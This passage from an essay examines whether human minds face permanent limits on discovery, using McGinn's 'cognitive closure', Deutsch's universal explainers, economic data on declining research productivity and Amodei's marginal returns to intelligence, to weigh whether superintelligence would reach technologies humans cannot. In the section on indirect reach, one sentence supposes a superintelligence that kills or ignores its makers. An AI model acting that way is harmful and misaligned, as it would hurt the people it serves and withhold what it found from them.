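The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), called such a limit "cognitive closure". By his definition, a kind of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, and humans things that monkeys can't. Electrons are real even though no monkey will ever form the concept of one. McGinn saw no reason to expect that humans can grasp everything.

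His main example was consciousness. He was sure that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but he thought people could never identify that property. We can observe our experiences by introspection and our neurons by studying the brain, but he thought neither method could show us how the experiences depend on the neurons. He also argued that a complete theory would cover the experiences of bats and should therefore teach us what echolocation is like for a bat, which seems impossible for a creature that can't echolocate. He admitted that the long history of failure was "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

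Even if McGinn is right, it is hard to name a technology we would have to do without. Doctors have used anaesthetics to make patients unconscious since the 1840s, without any theory of how the brain produces consciousness.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which will always elude us. In an essay on chomsky.info, he discusses Isaac Newton, who thought it absurd that one body could pull another across empty space and spent the rest of his life looking for a way around the absurdity. Newton's sense that this was absurd may be innate. The philosopher Michael Vlerick's *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (2017) describes experiments in which babies of three to eight months look longer at events that seem impossible to them. Psychologists concluded from this that babies expect objects to move one another only by touching.

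Physicists stopped trying to make intuitive sense of gravity and worked with the equations. Chomsky (2020) himself says that the sciences have had "remarkable results" since they lowered their aspirations after Newton. Engineers have steered a probe past Pluto using the force that Newton found absurd. McGinn (2014), in *Mysterianism Revisited*, suggests that perhaps nothing in nature is fully intelligible to us. If so, people have developed all their technology without full understanding, and a lack of understanding limits them less than it might seem to.

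Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, argued more generally that every finite mind has some built-in structure, which restricts the ideas it can form, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". But a superintelligence would also be a finite mind with a built-in structure, so by Fodor's argument there would be thoughts it couldn't think either. The stunting argument holds only if a superintelligence could think some of the thoughts that we can't.

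Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* describes several limits that apply in principle to every mind, including Kurt Gödel's proof that no useful formal system of mathematics can prove every truth it contains, and Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell whether any given program will ever stop. These limits don't support the stunting argument, because a superintelligence couldn't get past them either.

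### The dog that can't learn calculus

The most common argument for human limits is a comparison with other animals. No dog will ever learn calculus, and people evolved too, so it would be surprising if we had no limits. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that natural selection doesn't favour abilities that animals don't need, and our ancestors didn't need to understand the universe to have children.

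Pinker's point also applies to calculus, electrons and the theory of evolution. Our ancestors didn't need to know about any of them, yet people discovered them all. Selection for practical skills evidently also produced a good deal of ability that wasn't itself selected for.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in an essay for The Conversation, reports another reply from Daniel Dennett. A dog can't find out whether there is a largest prime number, but it can't understand the question either. People can ask questions, discuss them and come up with better ones. Dennett doubted that there are questions we understand perfectly well but could never answer.

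This is a good reason not to rely on the dog example, but it doesn't rule out such questions. McGinn describes an imaginary mind that can form ideas only by copying things it has perceived. It might notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never arrive at the idea of atoms, because it has never perceived one. It would understand the question but be permanently unable to answer it. Similarly, our being able to ask for a treatment that reverses ageing doesn't guarantee that we can find one.

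Whether people resemble this imaginary mind depends on how far they can extend their ways of forming ideas. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which can do only the operations built into them, while people are like general-purpose computers. Both machines are made of simple parts, but a general-purpose computer can run any program. If human thought crossed a similar threshold, we can't infer our limits from the dog's.

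### What a person with pencil and paper can do

In one respect, people have certainly crossed that threshold. In 1936, Turing analysed what a clerk does when calculating by hand. The clerk reads a symbol, follows a rule about what to write, moves to the next symbol and repeats. Turing described a simple machine that works the same way, and showed that a single such machine can imitate any other if given its rules. Almost all computer scientists accept that this machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure, a claim called the Church–Turing thesis.

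With a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time, a person could do everything Turing's machine can, and so could carry out any computation that a computer can, including the program of a superintelligence. But at one step a second, they would need about 32 years to do what a processor running a billion steps a second does in one second.

This result is called universality, and it proves that no computer could produce an answer that a person with the same program couldn't eventually produce by hand. The person might not understand the answer, though. Someone who had never heard of chess could work through a chess program's instructions with a pencil and beat the world champion without knowing that chess was a game. Universality also gives no method for finding the program. And it applies only to minds whose thinking is computation, while critics such as Roger Penrose deny that even human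 thinking is.

People could find technologies without understanding them, by crude trial and error. Any technology that factories can build has a description of finite length, so people could write down every possible text, starting with the shortest, and try to build whatever each one described. Most texts would be gibberish, but eventually they would reach a correct description of a treatment that reverses ageing, and they would recognise it because old patients would become young. If the treatment needed special equipment, a longer text would also include instructions for building it.

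Nobody could carry out this crude search in practice. With 100 different characters to choose from, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Some of the failed experiments might also kill everyone. But premise 2 is that *no amount* of time would be enough, and the search refutes this for a large class of technologies. If people can build a technology from written instructions and can tell that it works, they could discover it in principle, though doing so may be hopeless in practice.

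### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes the much bolder claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand any explanation that any mind could understand. He reasons that if brains can run any program, minds can differ only in their programs, speed and memory. People can learn new ways of thinking, and they can make up for a lack of speed or memory with computers and notebooks. Deutsch compares believing that some minds could understand things we never could to believing in the supernatural.

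If Deutsch is right, a quality superintelligence would have no insights that were permanently closed to us, and premise 2 could be true in practice but not in principle. But his argument moves from computing to explaining. The clerk who wins at chess shows that running the program of a mind that understands something is not the same as understanding it. Deutsch could reply that a person with enough extra memory and speed might absorb the program into their own thinking, but someone who had changed that much might themselves be a superintelligence.

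There is also no proof that a mind can produce every possible explanation. Turing could prove that one of his machines imitates all the rest because he had defined exactly what they do, but nobody has defined "explanation" precisely enough for a similar proof. The evidence for Deutsch's claim is mainly historical. People have gone from stone tools to general relativity with much the same brains, but this doesn't show that nothing lies beyond them.

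Opponents of the stunting argument don't need Deutsch's claim anyway, because people can obtain a technology without understanding why it works.

### Having a theory without grasping it

Boudry and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2020 paper. People have *representational access* to part of the world if they can develop an accurate scientific account of it. They have *imaginative access* if they can also grasp that account intuitively, but they can have representational access without this intuitive grasp.

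One of their examples is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can work out that it has 16 corners and 32 edges and calculate what its shadow would look like in three dimensions, but they can't picture it the way we can all picture a cube. Similarly, the predictions of quantum mechanics are extremely accurate, but Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it.

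The authors accuse McGinn of confusing what people find hard to understand with what they cannot discover. He concludes that the correct theory of consciousness is inaccessible to us, but much of his evidence is about how confused people feel when they think about consciousness. People also feel confused by quantum mechanics, but physicists still found the correct equations.

For the stunting argument, representational access matters most. Intuition still matters somewhat, because it helps researchers decide what to try. Boudry and colleagues say that experienced physicists can often sense that an answer is wrong before doing the detailed calculation, and consider such intuitions vital for work beyond the textbook. A field in which nobody could develop any intuition would probably advance slowly. But intuition improves with practice. The motion of the Earth once seemed as outlandish as quantum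 mechanics does now, yet physicists later used the familiar picture of planets orbiting the sun to make sense of the atom.

The same authors think McGinn and Chomsky focus too much on a brain working alone. People extend their senses with telescopes and Geiger counters, their memories with writing, and their reasoning with mathematics and computers. They also divide up work that no individual could understand as a whole, such as the search for the Higgs boson. People can combine these tools and use them to build new ones, and there is no known end to the process.

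Vlerick (2017) makes a related argument that tools give people infinitely many possible ways to represent the world. But an infinite collection can still leave things out, as the set of even numbers leaves out 7. Vlerick accepts that alien scientists might represent the world in ways we couldn't follow. He denies only that this would prevent us from representing the same things in our own way.

### A proof that nobody can read

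Mathematicians have at least one proof that no human could ever read through. It concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third (9 + 16 = 25). The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether all the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple.

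Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the positive whole numbers can't be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers where a² + b² = c²). The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided this way, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to divide the larger set, a number with 2,356 digits, so checking them one at a time was impossible. The researchers translated the problem into logic and had a program split it into a million smaller problems, each of which ruled out huge numbers of arrangements at once. A cluster of 800 processor cores finished the job in about two days.

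The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Someone reading 25 characters a second without sleeping would need about 250,000 years to read it. Heule and colleagues call proofs of this kind "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. They trust the result because another program checked every step, and they published a 68-gigabyte file that anyone can use to reconstruct the proof and check it again.

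People can understand a little of what goes wrong at 7,825. In every successful division of the smaller set, 5,180 and 5,865 end up in one group while 625 and 7,800 end up in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't join either group. But mathematicians know that those four numbers must always be divided this way only because a computer showed it.

This is a clear case of people making a discovery whose reasons they can't survey, and the software they used falls far short of superintelligence. Programs of this type are useful for many problems, including checking computer hardware designs, but only after somebody has translated the problem into logic. The case is also favourable because the question had a yes-or-no answer, people could state it exactly, and they could specify in advance everything the program had to rule out. It doesn't show that a program could supply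 a concept that nobody has, which McGinn's imaginary mind would need to discover atoms.

The lack of understanding may not be due to human limitations, either. Heule and colleagues ask whether a shorter, readable proof exists or whether an enormous list of cases is the best possible. If the list is the best possible, a superintelligence could read it faster than we can but would find no deeper idea in it.

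### Who has to prove what

Boudry and colleagues conclude that people who believe in permanent mysteries bear the burden of proof. For each alleged mystery, these believers should show that no possible combination of tools, including ones nobody has invented yet, would bring us any closer to a solution.

To support this, the authors imagine alien anthropologists visiting the Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that humans had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and so would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human brains have hardly changed since.

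The demand is a fair one to make of McGinn, who declared that human intelligence will *never* unravel the mystery of consciousness. To know that, he would have to know a great deal about consciousness, the human mind and why the mind can't explain consciousness, and his own theory seems to rule out knowing that much. The demand is less fair to people who make the stunting argument, because they claim only that humans can't develop some technologies and don't have to name them.

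This demand is also impossible to meet, even if closure is real, because we can't examine every tool that people might invent over the next million years. Failing to meet it therefore isn't evidence for or against closure. The opposite claim, that every possible discovery is open to us, is just as hard to prove. Boudry and colleagues accept this, and say that some areas of reality may never be fully represented. Their argument is a good reason not to be confident that closure is real, though it's a poor reason to reject the idea.

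The record of past discoveries is less reassuring than it looks, because it contains only things that human minds were able to discover. The British astronomer Arthur Eddington described a similar error, in which a scientist fishes with a net whose holes are two inches wide and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

Boudry and colleagues also think that people are more likely to get bogged down in a swamp than to hit a wall. Progress would become slower and more expensive, but never impossible. This is plausible, but slowing progress can also limit people permanently. Suppose that science makes 100 units of progress this century, and that each century brings half as much as the one before. Progress never stops, but the total never reaches 200. If progress slowed more gently, so that the second century brought half of the first century's progress, the third a third and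 the fourth a quarter, the total would eventually pass any level. So even without a wall, whether people face a permanent limit depends on how quickly the returns diminish.

Finally, "no possible combination of tools" needs an exception for superintelligence. If superintelligence counts as a tool, the optimists and the supporters of the stunting argument may not disagree, because both could say that people will eventually reach every discovery by building something that can.

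### Direct and indirect reach

That possibility is what the distinction between direct and indirect reach describes. Bostrom's reasons for thinking that all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, a view that *Superintelligence 5* reports only briefly, can be spelled out like this:

1. If one mind can build another and put it to work, everything the second mind can do is within the first mind's indirect reach.
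2. So is everything that the second mind could build, and everything that *those* creations could do.
3. A speed superintelligence could do thousands of years of research on better minds and eventually build a quality superintelligence. A quality superintelligence could design faster hardware or large teams of minds, and a collective superintelligence could do either.
4. Each can therefore reach whatever the others can, so their indirect reach is equal.

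This reasoning doesn't require the first mind to be a superintelligence. If people can build any one of the three, they can indirectly reach everything that all three can. The only condition is that the superintelligence shares what it finds. One that killed or ignored its makers would make many discoveries, but people wouldn't get them.

Not every mind belongs to this group, since dogs will never build a person, however long they have. But there are some reasons to think that people do belong. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so building a mind can't require a complete theory of minds. AI developers also work partly by trial and error, training systems on vast amounts of data and keeping what performs well, often without knowing how it works inside. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), a paper on the limits of physics, points to another route, improving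 the human brain by design, though it is far from clear whether such improvements could continue without limit.

*Superintelligence 8*, a later post in the same reading group, summarises what Bostrom calls the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. This is the level of ability at which a civilisation could eventually colonise much of the reachable universe, provided that it was patient, careful about existential risks, united and free of opponents. Bostrom seems to think that human intelligence already meets this threshold. However, real human civilisation is neither united nor especially patient, and a civilisation that did meet those conditions would probably build better minds along the way. His claim therefore supports the idea that people can reach technological maturity, but it does not show that they could do so with human intelligence alone.

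Building a superintelligence might itself depend on an idea that people are incapable of having, which would leave us on a plateau like Vinge's. Civilisation would then be permanently limited, and no decision about AI could change that.

If people can build a superintelligence, they can indirectly reach discoveries they couldn't make themselves. Technologies would then be locked out only for a civilisation that declined to build better minds or never got round to it. This claim is narrower than "there are things humans can't discover", but it is the one that matters in arguments about banning superintelligence forever.

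### What we can't even conceive of

The examples so far are all things people have at least thought about. David Wolpert (2022), a physicist and computer scientist, asks what we could know about things we can't conceive of. In remarks quoted on the Santa Fe Institute's page about his essay, he gives the example of his dog, which can fetch a ball but presumably can't imagine that the metal can its food comes in was once rock. The question of where the can came from never occurs to the dog.

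Wolpert thinks that language is "horribly limited", though people usually praise it for extending our thinking. Since people also express mathematics in language, he suspects that human mathematics may be just as limited. A proof or theory is always a finite string of symbols, and he sees no guarantee that such strings can describe all of reality.

This worry is more serious for knowledge in general than for technology. A superintelligence would also have to send a design to a factory as a finite string of symbols, and that string is on the crude search's list. But people could find it there only if they could tell that the machine worked, which requires some idea of what it is supposed to do. Otherwise they might build it, see nothing of interest happen and throw it away. If any technologies are out of reach in principle, they are most likely those that people could build without recognising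 that they worked.

Nobody could give an example of a discovery that is beyond people in principle. We can't name a technology we can't conceive of, and if we can name one, we can observe only that people have tried and failed so far, which would also be true if it were merely difficult. In the 17th century, John Locke thought, with good reason at the time, that the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and he seems to have been wrong. We can be sure that calculus is beyond dogs only because we understand both calculus and dogs. To be equally sure about ourselves, we would need to hear it from a more capable mind that understood both us and the discovery. This may be why Wolpert suggests that contact with aliens or a computer more capable than its makers might offer an escape.

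The absence of examples is therefore no evidence against closure, because there would be none either way. It is no evidence for closure either.

Some of these inconceivable technologies might still do us good. A dog has no idea what a vaccine is but is better off for having had one. The dog's owner can see the benefit, though, and the dog would notice the difference between being ill and being well. If a technology improved human lives in ways people could notice, they could recognise its success without understanding how it worked, so the crude search would cover it. That leaves technologies whose benefits no human could ever notice. Whether a human civilisation loses anything by lacking them is a question about value.

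## Could discoveries stay out of reach in practice?

The crude search through every possible text would eventually produce a treatment that reverses ageing, but perhaps only long after the last person had died. On the weaker reading of premise 2, some discoveries would take more research than humanity will ever do, even if they are not beyond the human mind.

Nobody can know exactly how much research a discovery will take before making it. But economists have measured how much research it takes to keep technology improving at a steady rate, and by most of their measures, that amount has been rising for decades.

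### Eighteen times the research for the same progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers raise crop yields by 2 per cent a year, and it later takes 4,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

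"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of college-educated men. The result is the number of such men the money could have hired, so researchers who earn less because they are less talented count for less.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In the study's 2017 working paper, they treat this as steady growth of 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, and estimate that the research effort behind it rose eighteenfold. The estimate depends on whose spending they count. The increase is eightfold on their narrowest measure of the whole industry, and about 350-fold for Intel and AMD alone.

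The working paper reports falls in many other areas:

| What researchers were improving | Period | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 1930s to 2000s | Fell 41-fold |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields, counting seed research only | 1969–2009 | Fell 52-fold |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | Fell 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | Rose by 1.3 per cent a year |
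| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | Fell 5-fold |
| Deaths from heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | Fell 25-fold |

Research productivity across the US economy halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline.

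Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining. The gain from each published clinical trial then fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

### Harder by what measure?

In this study, Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a percentage improvement. They acknowledge that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, asks why exponential growth should be the benchmark.

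For computer chips, the choice of benchmark matters a great deal. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and so did the number added each year. The number of researchers grew eighteenfold, so each researcher was adding more than 150,000 times as many transistors a year as in 1971. By this measure, ideas have become much easier to find.

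Counting absolute gains instead of percentages makes much less difference for crops. Yields of the four crops in the study roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so counting extra bushels would account for a factor of about two, which is far too little to explain the decline for corn.

Other economists argue that research is still productive and that the difficulty lies in turning its results into growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) measured ideas by counting patents instead of inferring them from growth. Across US private-sector firms, patents per dollar of R&D rose from the late 1970s to the 2010s. A firm that spent 1 per cent more on R&D tended to obtain 0.26 per cent more patents in the early years and 0.48 per cent more by 2016. "Breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, also rose relative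 to R&D spending.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay based on an earlier version of that research, explains how good ideas could fail to produce growth. Suppose scientists keep breeding better seeds, but farmers don't buy them because they haven't heard of them or don't want the risk. Yields would stagnate even though the research had succeeded. The essay mostly blames markets in which less productive firms keep their customers.

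Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, estimate that the return on an extra dollar of R&D in US manufacturing has doubled since the 1970s. They ask why companies would keep raising their research budgets if research were getting 8 to 10 per cent less productive every year. They think that firms now find useful ideas more easily, but that rivals make those ideas obsolete sooner. For example, VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program introduced in 1979, lost its lead soon after Lotus released a better one in 1983.

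These objections weaken the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but patents are an imperfect measure too. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the rest may matter more for growth and be getting harder to find. Slow markets are also a poor explanation for the chip figures, because customers were eager to buy better chips. Nor do they explain the drug figures very well, because a new drug enters the count when regulators approve it, before most patients can buy it. (Stricter regulation might explain some of that decline.)

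The dispute remains open. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that researchers have also criticised the alternative explanations, and that at least five measures of research productivity do not rise and fall together. But even if Bloom and colleagues are right, they have shown only that steady growth requires more and more research. For premise 2 to be true in practice, some valuable discovery would have to require more research than humanity will ever do.

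### The burden of knowledge

Discoveries could become more expensive because people make the easy ones first. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, Bloom's co-author) has another explanation. As knowledge accumulates, each new generation has more to learn before it can add anything. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), he argues that people respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly. Both responses reduce what each person can discover alone, so researchers rely more on teams.

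If scientists finish their training at 30 and retire at 70, they have 40 years to make discoveries. If training took one year longer every two decades, then in 800 years scientists would finish it at 70 and have no time left to make discoveries.

People avoid this by specialising, since nobody has to learn all of biology to study one protein. In an earlier version of his paper, from 2005, Jones tested six predictions of the theory against data on individual inventors and found evidence consistent with each. Bloom and colleagues also cite his findings that the age at which inventors obtain their first patent has risen and that research teams have grown.

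The amount researchers must learn may not grow as fast as the total amount of knowledge, because good theories replace long lists of facts. An astronomer who knows the law of gravity doesn't have to memorise old tables of planetary positions. Students now learn calculus in a few months, although it took some of the best mathematicians in history to invent it.

The burden of knowledge limits individuals, but premise 2 is about whole societies. A person can hold only a handful of unfamiliar items in mind at once and lives for about a century at most, but a society can write things down, divide up the work and pass unfinished projects on to the next generation.

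Societies are also limited, because they have only so many researchers and so much time, and their members have to combine what they know. A team of ten people contains 45 pairs who might need to talk, while a team of 1,000 contains 499,500. This is manageable if the problem splits into parts, because then most pairs never need to talk.

Limits on individuals become limits on the whole society when a problem can't be divided among people. Suppose that only someone who had mastered forty fields could think of the key idea for treating ageing, and that this would take 200 years of study. Hiring more specialists wouldn't help much. Longer working lives would help, but people might need the treatment to live that long. They might still succeed by writing better textbooks that shorten the study, or by finding the treatment through experiments without having the key idea.

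### A million years of slowing progress

Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy cover about 85 years, and the stunting argument is about forever. One way to extend them is with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

growth rate of technology = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and the constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and if λ is lower, the growth rate less than doubles. The exponent β determines how quickly progress gets harder. If β is 3, doubling the level of technology cuts the growth rate to one-eighth for the same number of researchers.

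The 2017 working paper puts β at 3.4 for the US economy, and a value of about 3 is common in later work. Suppose that λ is 1, β is 3, technology is now growing by 1 per cent a year, and the number of researchers never changes. If today's level of technology is 1, the growth rate is always 0.01 ÷ A³. The amount added to A each year is the growth rate times A, or 0.01 ÷ A², and with a little calculus it follows that A³ rises by 0.03 every year. After t years:

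A = (1 + 0.03t)^(1/3)

Technology would reach twice today's level after 233 years, four times after 2,100 years and eight times after about 17,000. After a million years it would be about 31 times today's level and still growing, but by only about 0.00003 per cent a year.

A shrinking research force gives a very different result. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones (2022) notes that women in many rich countries already have fewer than the roughly two children each needed to keep the population steady. He cites United Nations figures from 2019 showing an average of 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. He asks what would happen to ideas if the world's population kept falling.

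If L shrinks by 1 per cent a year, all future research adds up to 100 years of research at today's rate. A therefore approaches a limit of 4^(1/3), or about 1.59, times today's level, which is the level a constant research force would reach in 100 years. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

| Years from now | Level of technology with constant L | Level of technology if L shrinks by 1 per cent a year |
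|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.59 |
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 1.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 31 | 1.59 |

In the shrinking case, civilisation could level off for good only if the decline continued forever. At 1 per cent a year, eight billion people would become fewer than one in about 2,300 years. That is a slow extinction, and the stunting argument is about a humanity that survives. If the decline stopped when a tenth of today's researchers were left, A would keep rising and reach about 14 after a million years. Jones also distinguishes a small population from a shrinking one, and mentions that evolution might eventually favour groups that have more children.

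With a constant research force there is no ceiling, but some discoveries could still be out of reach in practice. Suppose one technology becomes feasible when A reaches 10, and another when it reaches 50. People would get the first after about 33,000 years and the second after about 4.2 million years. A civilisation that lasts a million years would therefore get the first technology late and never get the second.

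### How far to trust the equation

The answer depends heavily on β. If β were 1 instead of 3, technology after a million years would be about 10,000 times today's level instead of 31 times. If β were 0.2, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for computer chips, it would be about 32 million billion times today's level, though physical limits would presumably stop progress long before it got that far.

Fort and colleagues object that economists can make this equation fit any history by choosing a different β for each period or industry. They also cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who found that research productivity falls temporarily as more people move from production into research. If so, the β of the past 85 years would be a poor guide to a civilisation whose research force had stopped growing.

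Over the long run, however, progress has generally sped up. A forum post, *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, accepts that ideas get harder to find but adds that people also get better at finding them. It treats the slowdown of the past 50 years as the exception. But much of the speedup came from population growth, which can't continue for a million years on one planet.

Another problem is that A measures productivity, so it doesn't show which inventions a civilisation has. At 2 per cent growth a year, roughly the long-run American rate, income per person rises about twentyfold in 150 years. A Victorian who knew this would happen would still not have known whether it would bring antibiotics, aeroplanes or computers. Similarly, a civilisation with 31 times our productivity might have reversed ageing, or it might only have made goods such as houses much cheaper.

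It is also not known what level of A corresponds to technological maturity. If it is 20, a constant research force would get there in about 270,000 years and there would be no permanent limit. If it is 20,000, people would run out of time when A reached 31.

### What a million times more speed would buy

The equation averages over many kinds of problem, and some get harder much faster than it implies. Suppose that reversing ageing requires the right combination of changes to the body's chemistry. Researchers can make or omit each change, and a combination does nothing unless every choice is right. Each extra possible change doubles the number of combinations to try, so there are 1,024 with 10 possible changes and about a million with 20.

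If people tested a million combinations a year for a million years, they would test a trillion, enough to cover every combination of about 40 changes. Each extra change doubles the number of combinations, and 20 doublings multiply it by just over a million, so a civilisation that worked a million times faster could cover only about 60 changes. If the treatment depended on 100 changes, neither civilisation would find it this way.

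Extra speed helps more in the idea-production model, where a million times as much research eventually produces about 100 times the level of technology if β = 3. But a particular discovery may not behave like the average, and raw speed helps very little in a search like this one.

A better method can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If researchers could test each change separately and see whether it helped, 100 changes would take 100 tests instead of about 10³⁰. Similarly, the computer proof about Pythagorean triples worked because the program didn't have to check arrangements one by one.

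Adding more changes is therefore enough to describe a discovery that is out of reach in practice, but it is much harder to describe one that people would miss and a faster mind would make. In this example, such discoveries fall in a narrow range, from about 40 changes to about 60. Above 60 or so, a superintelligence would need a better method, and the stunting argument would also require that people never find that method themselves.

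### The three test cases

None of this evidence shows that any of the three test cases is out of reach in practice. If the technologies are possible at all, the evidence fits "only delayed" better than "out of reach", though more clearly in some cases than in others.

**Self-replicating interstellar probes** are the case these studies cover least, because none measured research on spacecraft. Bloom and colleagues mention that the speed of aeroplanes may improve slowly because β is large, which is a little discouraging for probes. But much of the engineering seems to divide into steps, and cost would become less of an obstacle as productivity grows. A project that would take the whole world's output for ten years today would take about four months for a civilisation 31 times as productive. If the control system also divides into parts, people probably face only a delay.

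The closest parallel to **molecular manufacturing** is computer chips, since both depend on making small things precisely. Chips became steadily more expensive to improve, but they had the lowest β in the study and improved enormously. Their parts can't shrink below the size of atoms, but that limit would stop a superintelligence too. The main risk for people is that a molecular machine, like the combination search, might need thousands of parts to all be right before it does anything useful. The chip figures provide no evidence that molecular machines are like this, but they don't rule it out.

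**Reversing ageing** is the hardest case to judge. In the countries where women live longest, their life expectancy has risen by about 2.4 years a decade since 1840. If that continued, it would take roughly 3,800 years to rise from about 85 to 1,000, which would be a very long delay but not a permanent limit.

The trend doesn't measure progress against ageing itself. People have mostly gained those years by avoiding particular causes of death, and they could cure one disease after another and still be frail at 100. Each cure also has a limited effect. Bloom and colleagues estimate the years of life a cure saves by multiplying the disease's share of all deaths by the average number of years each victim loses. By this method, curing a disease that causes a quarter of deaths and takes ten years from each victim would add only two and a half years to average life expectancy.

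Whether a cure for ageing would stay out of reach in practice depends on how the processes behind ageing interact. Even very unproductive research would eventually succeed if each repair brought a small benefit, but people could search for a million years in vain if nothing worked until a hundred repairs were all in place. We can't tell which is true from the record of medical research or from the idea-production model.

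## Would more intelligence deliver the missing discoveries?

If people can never reverse ageing by their own efforts, a superintelligence might not manage it either. According to Premise 3, a superintelligence would develop at least some of the technologies that people can't. But a superintelligence is defined only as something that thinks much better than we do, and some problems may be too hard for both of us. In the combination search, neither our civilisation nor one working a million times faster could find a treatment that depended on 100 simultaneous changes.

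The premise also depends on why people fail to make these discoveries. If they lack a good enough idea, a better mind could supply it, but greater intelligence may not help much if they lack time, measurements or permission to run a trial.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Economists would say the marginal returns to pilots are low. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and over what period. He lists five things that could hold research back even if intelligence were plentiful.

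One limit on what more intelligence could deliver is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If a project takes ten years of thinking and ten years of waiting for results, a mind a million times faster would finish the thinking in about five minutes, but the project would still take ten years. This limits how quickly a superintelligence could change the world, but it doesn't limit people permanently, because a civilisation with a million years ahead of it can wait.

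More intelligence may not help much when researchers lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger particle accelerator built sooner. Kevin Kelly, who doubted that human intelligence could be far exceeded, calls the belief that thinking alone produces progress "thinkism". He says that nobody will find out how cells age just by thinking about it. But sometimes the measurements already exist and only the idea is missing. Johannes Kepler, for example, used Tycho Brahe's observations to work out that Mars moves in an ellipse.

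Chaotic systems, such as three stars orbiting one another, are also hard to predict far ahead, because tiny errors in measuring their starting positions soon grow into enormous ones. If the error in a forecast grew tenfold every day, measuring the starting conditions a billion times more precisely would extend the forecast by only nine days. Amodei thinks even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people can with today's computers.

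Laws and habits are obstacles too. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that work but have had much less impact than they could have, because of regulation or misplaced fears. A superintelligence that respected people's wishes would face many of the same restrictions. If nobody volunteered for a trial of an ageing treatment, for example, it would have to find another way to test the treatment.

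The last item is physical law, which no mind can get around. Amodei expects intelligent researchers to find ways around many of the other obstacles over time. For example, they might experiment on cells in a dish instead of live animals, or make clinical trials cheaper. The stunting argument is about the very long run, when such workarounds matter most. But people can look for them too, so premise 3 is true only if a superintelligence would find some that people never could.

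### When the only way to find out is to wait

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process "computationally irreducible" if the only way to learn its outcome is, in effect, to go through all its steps.

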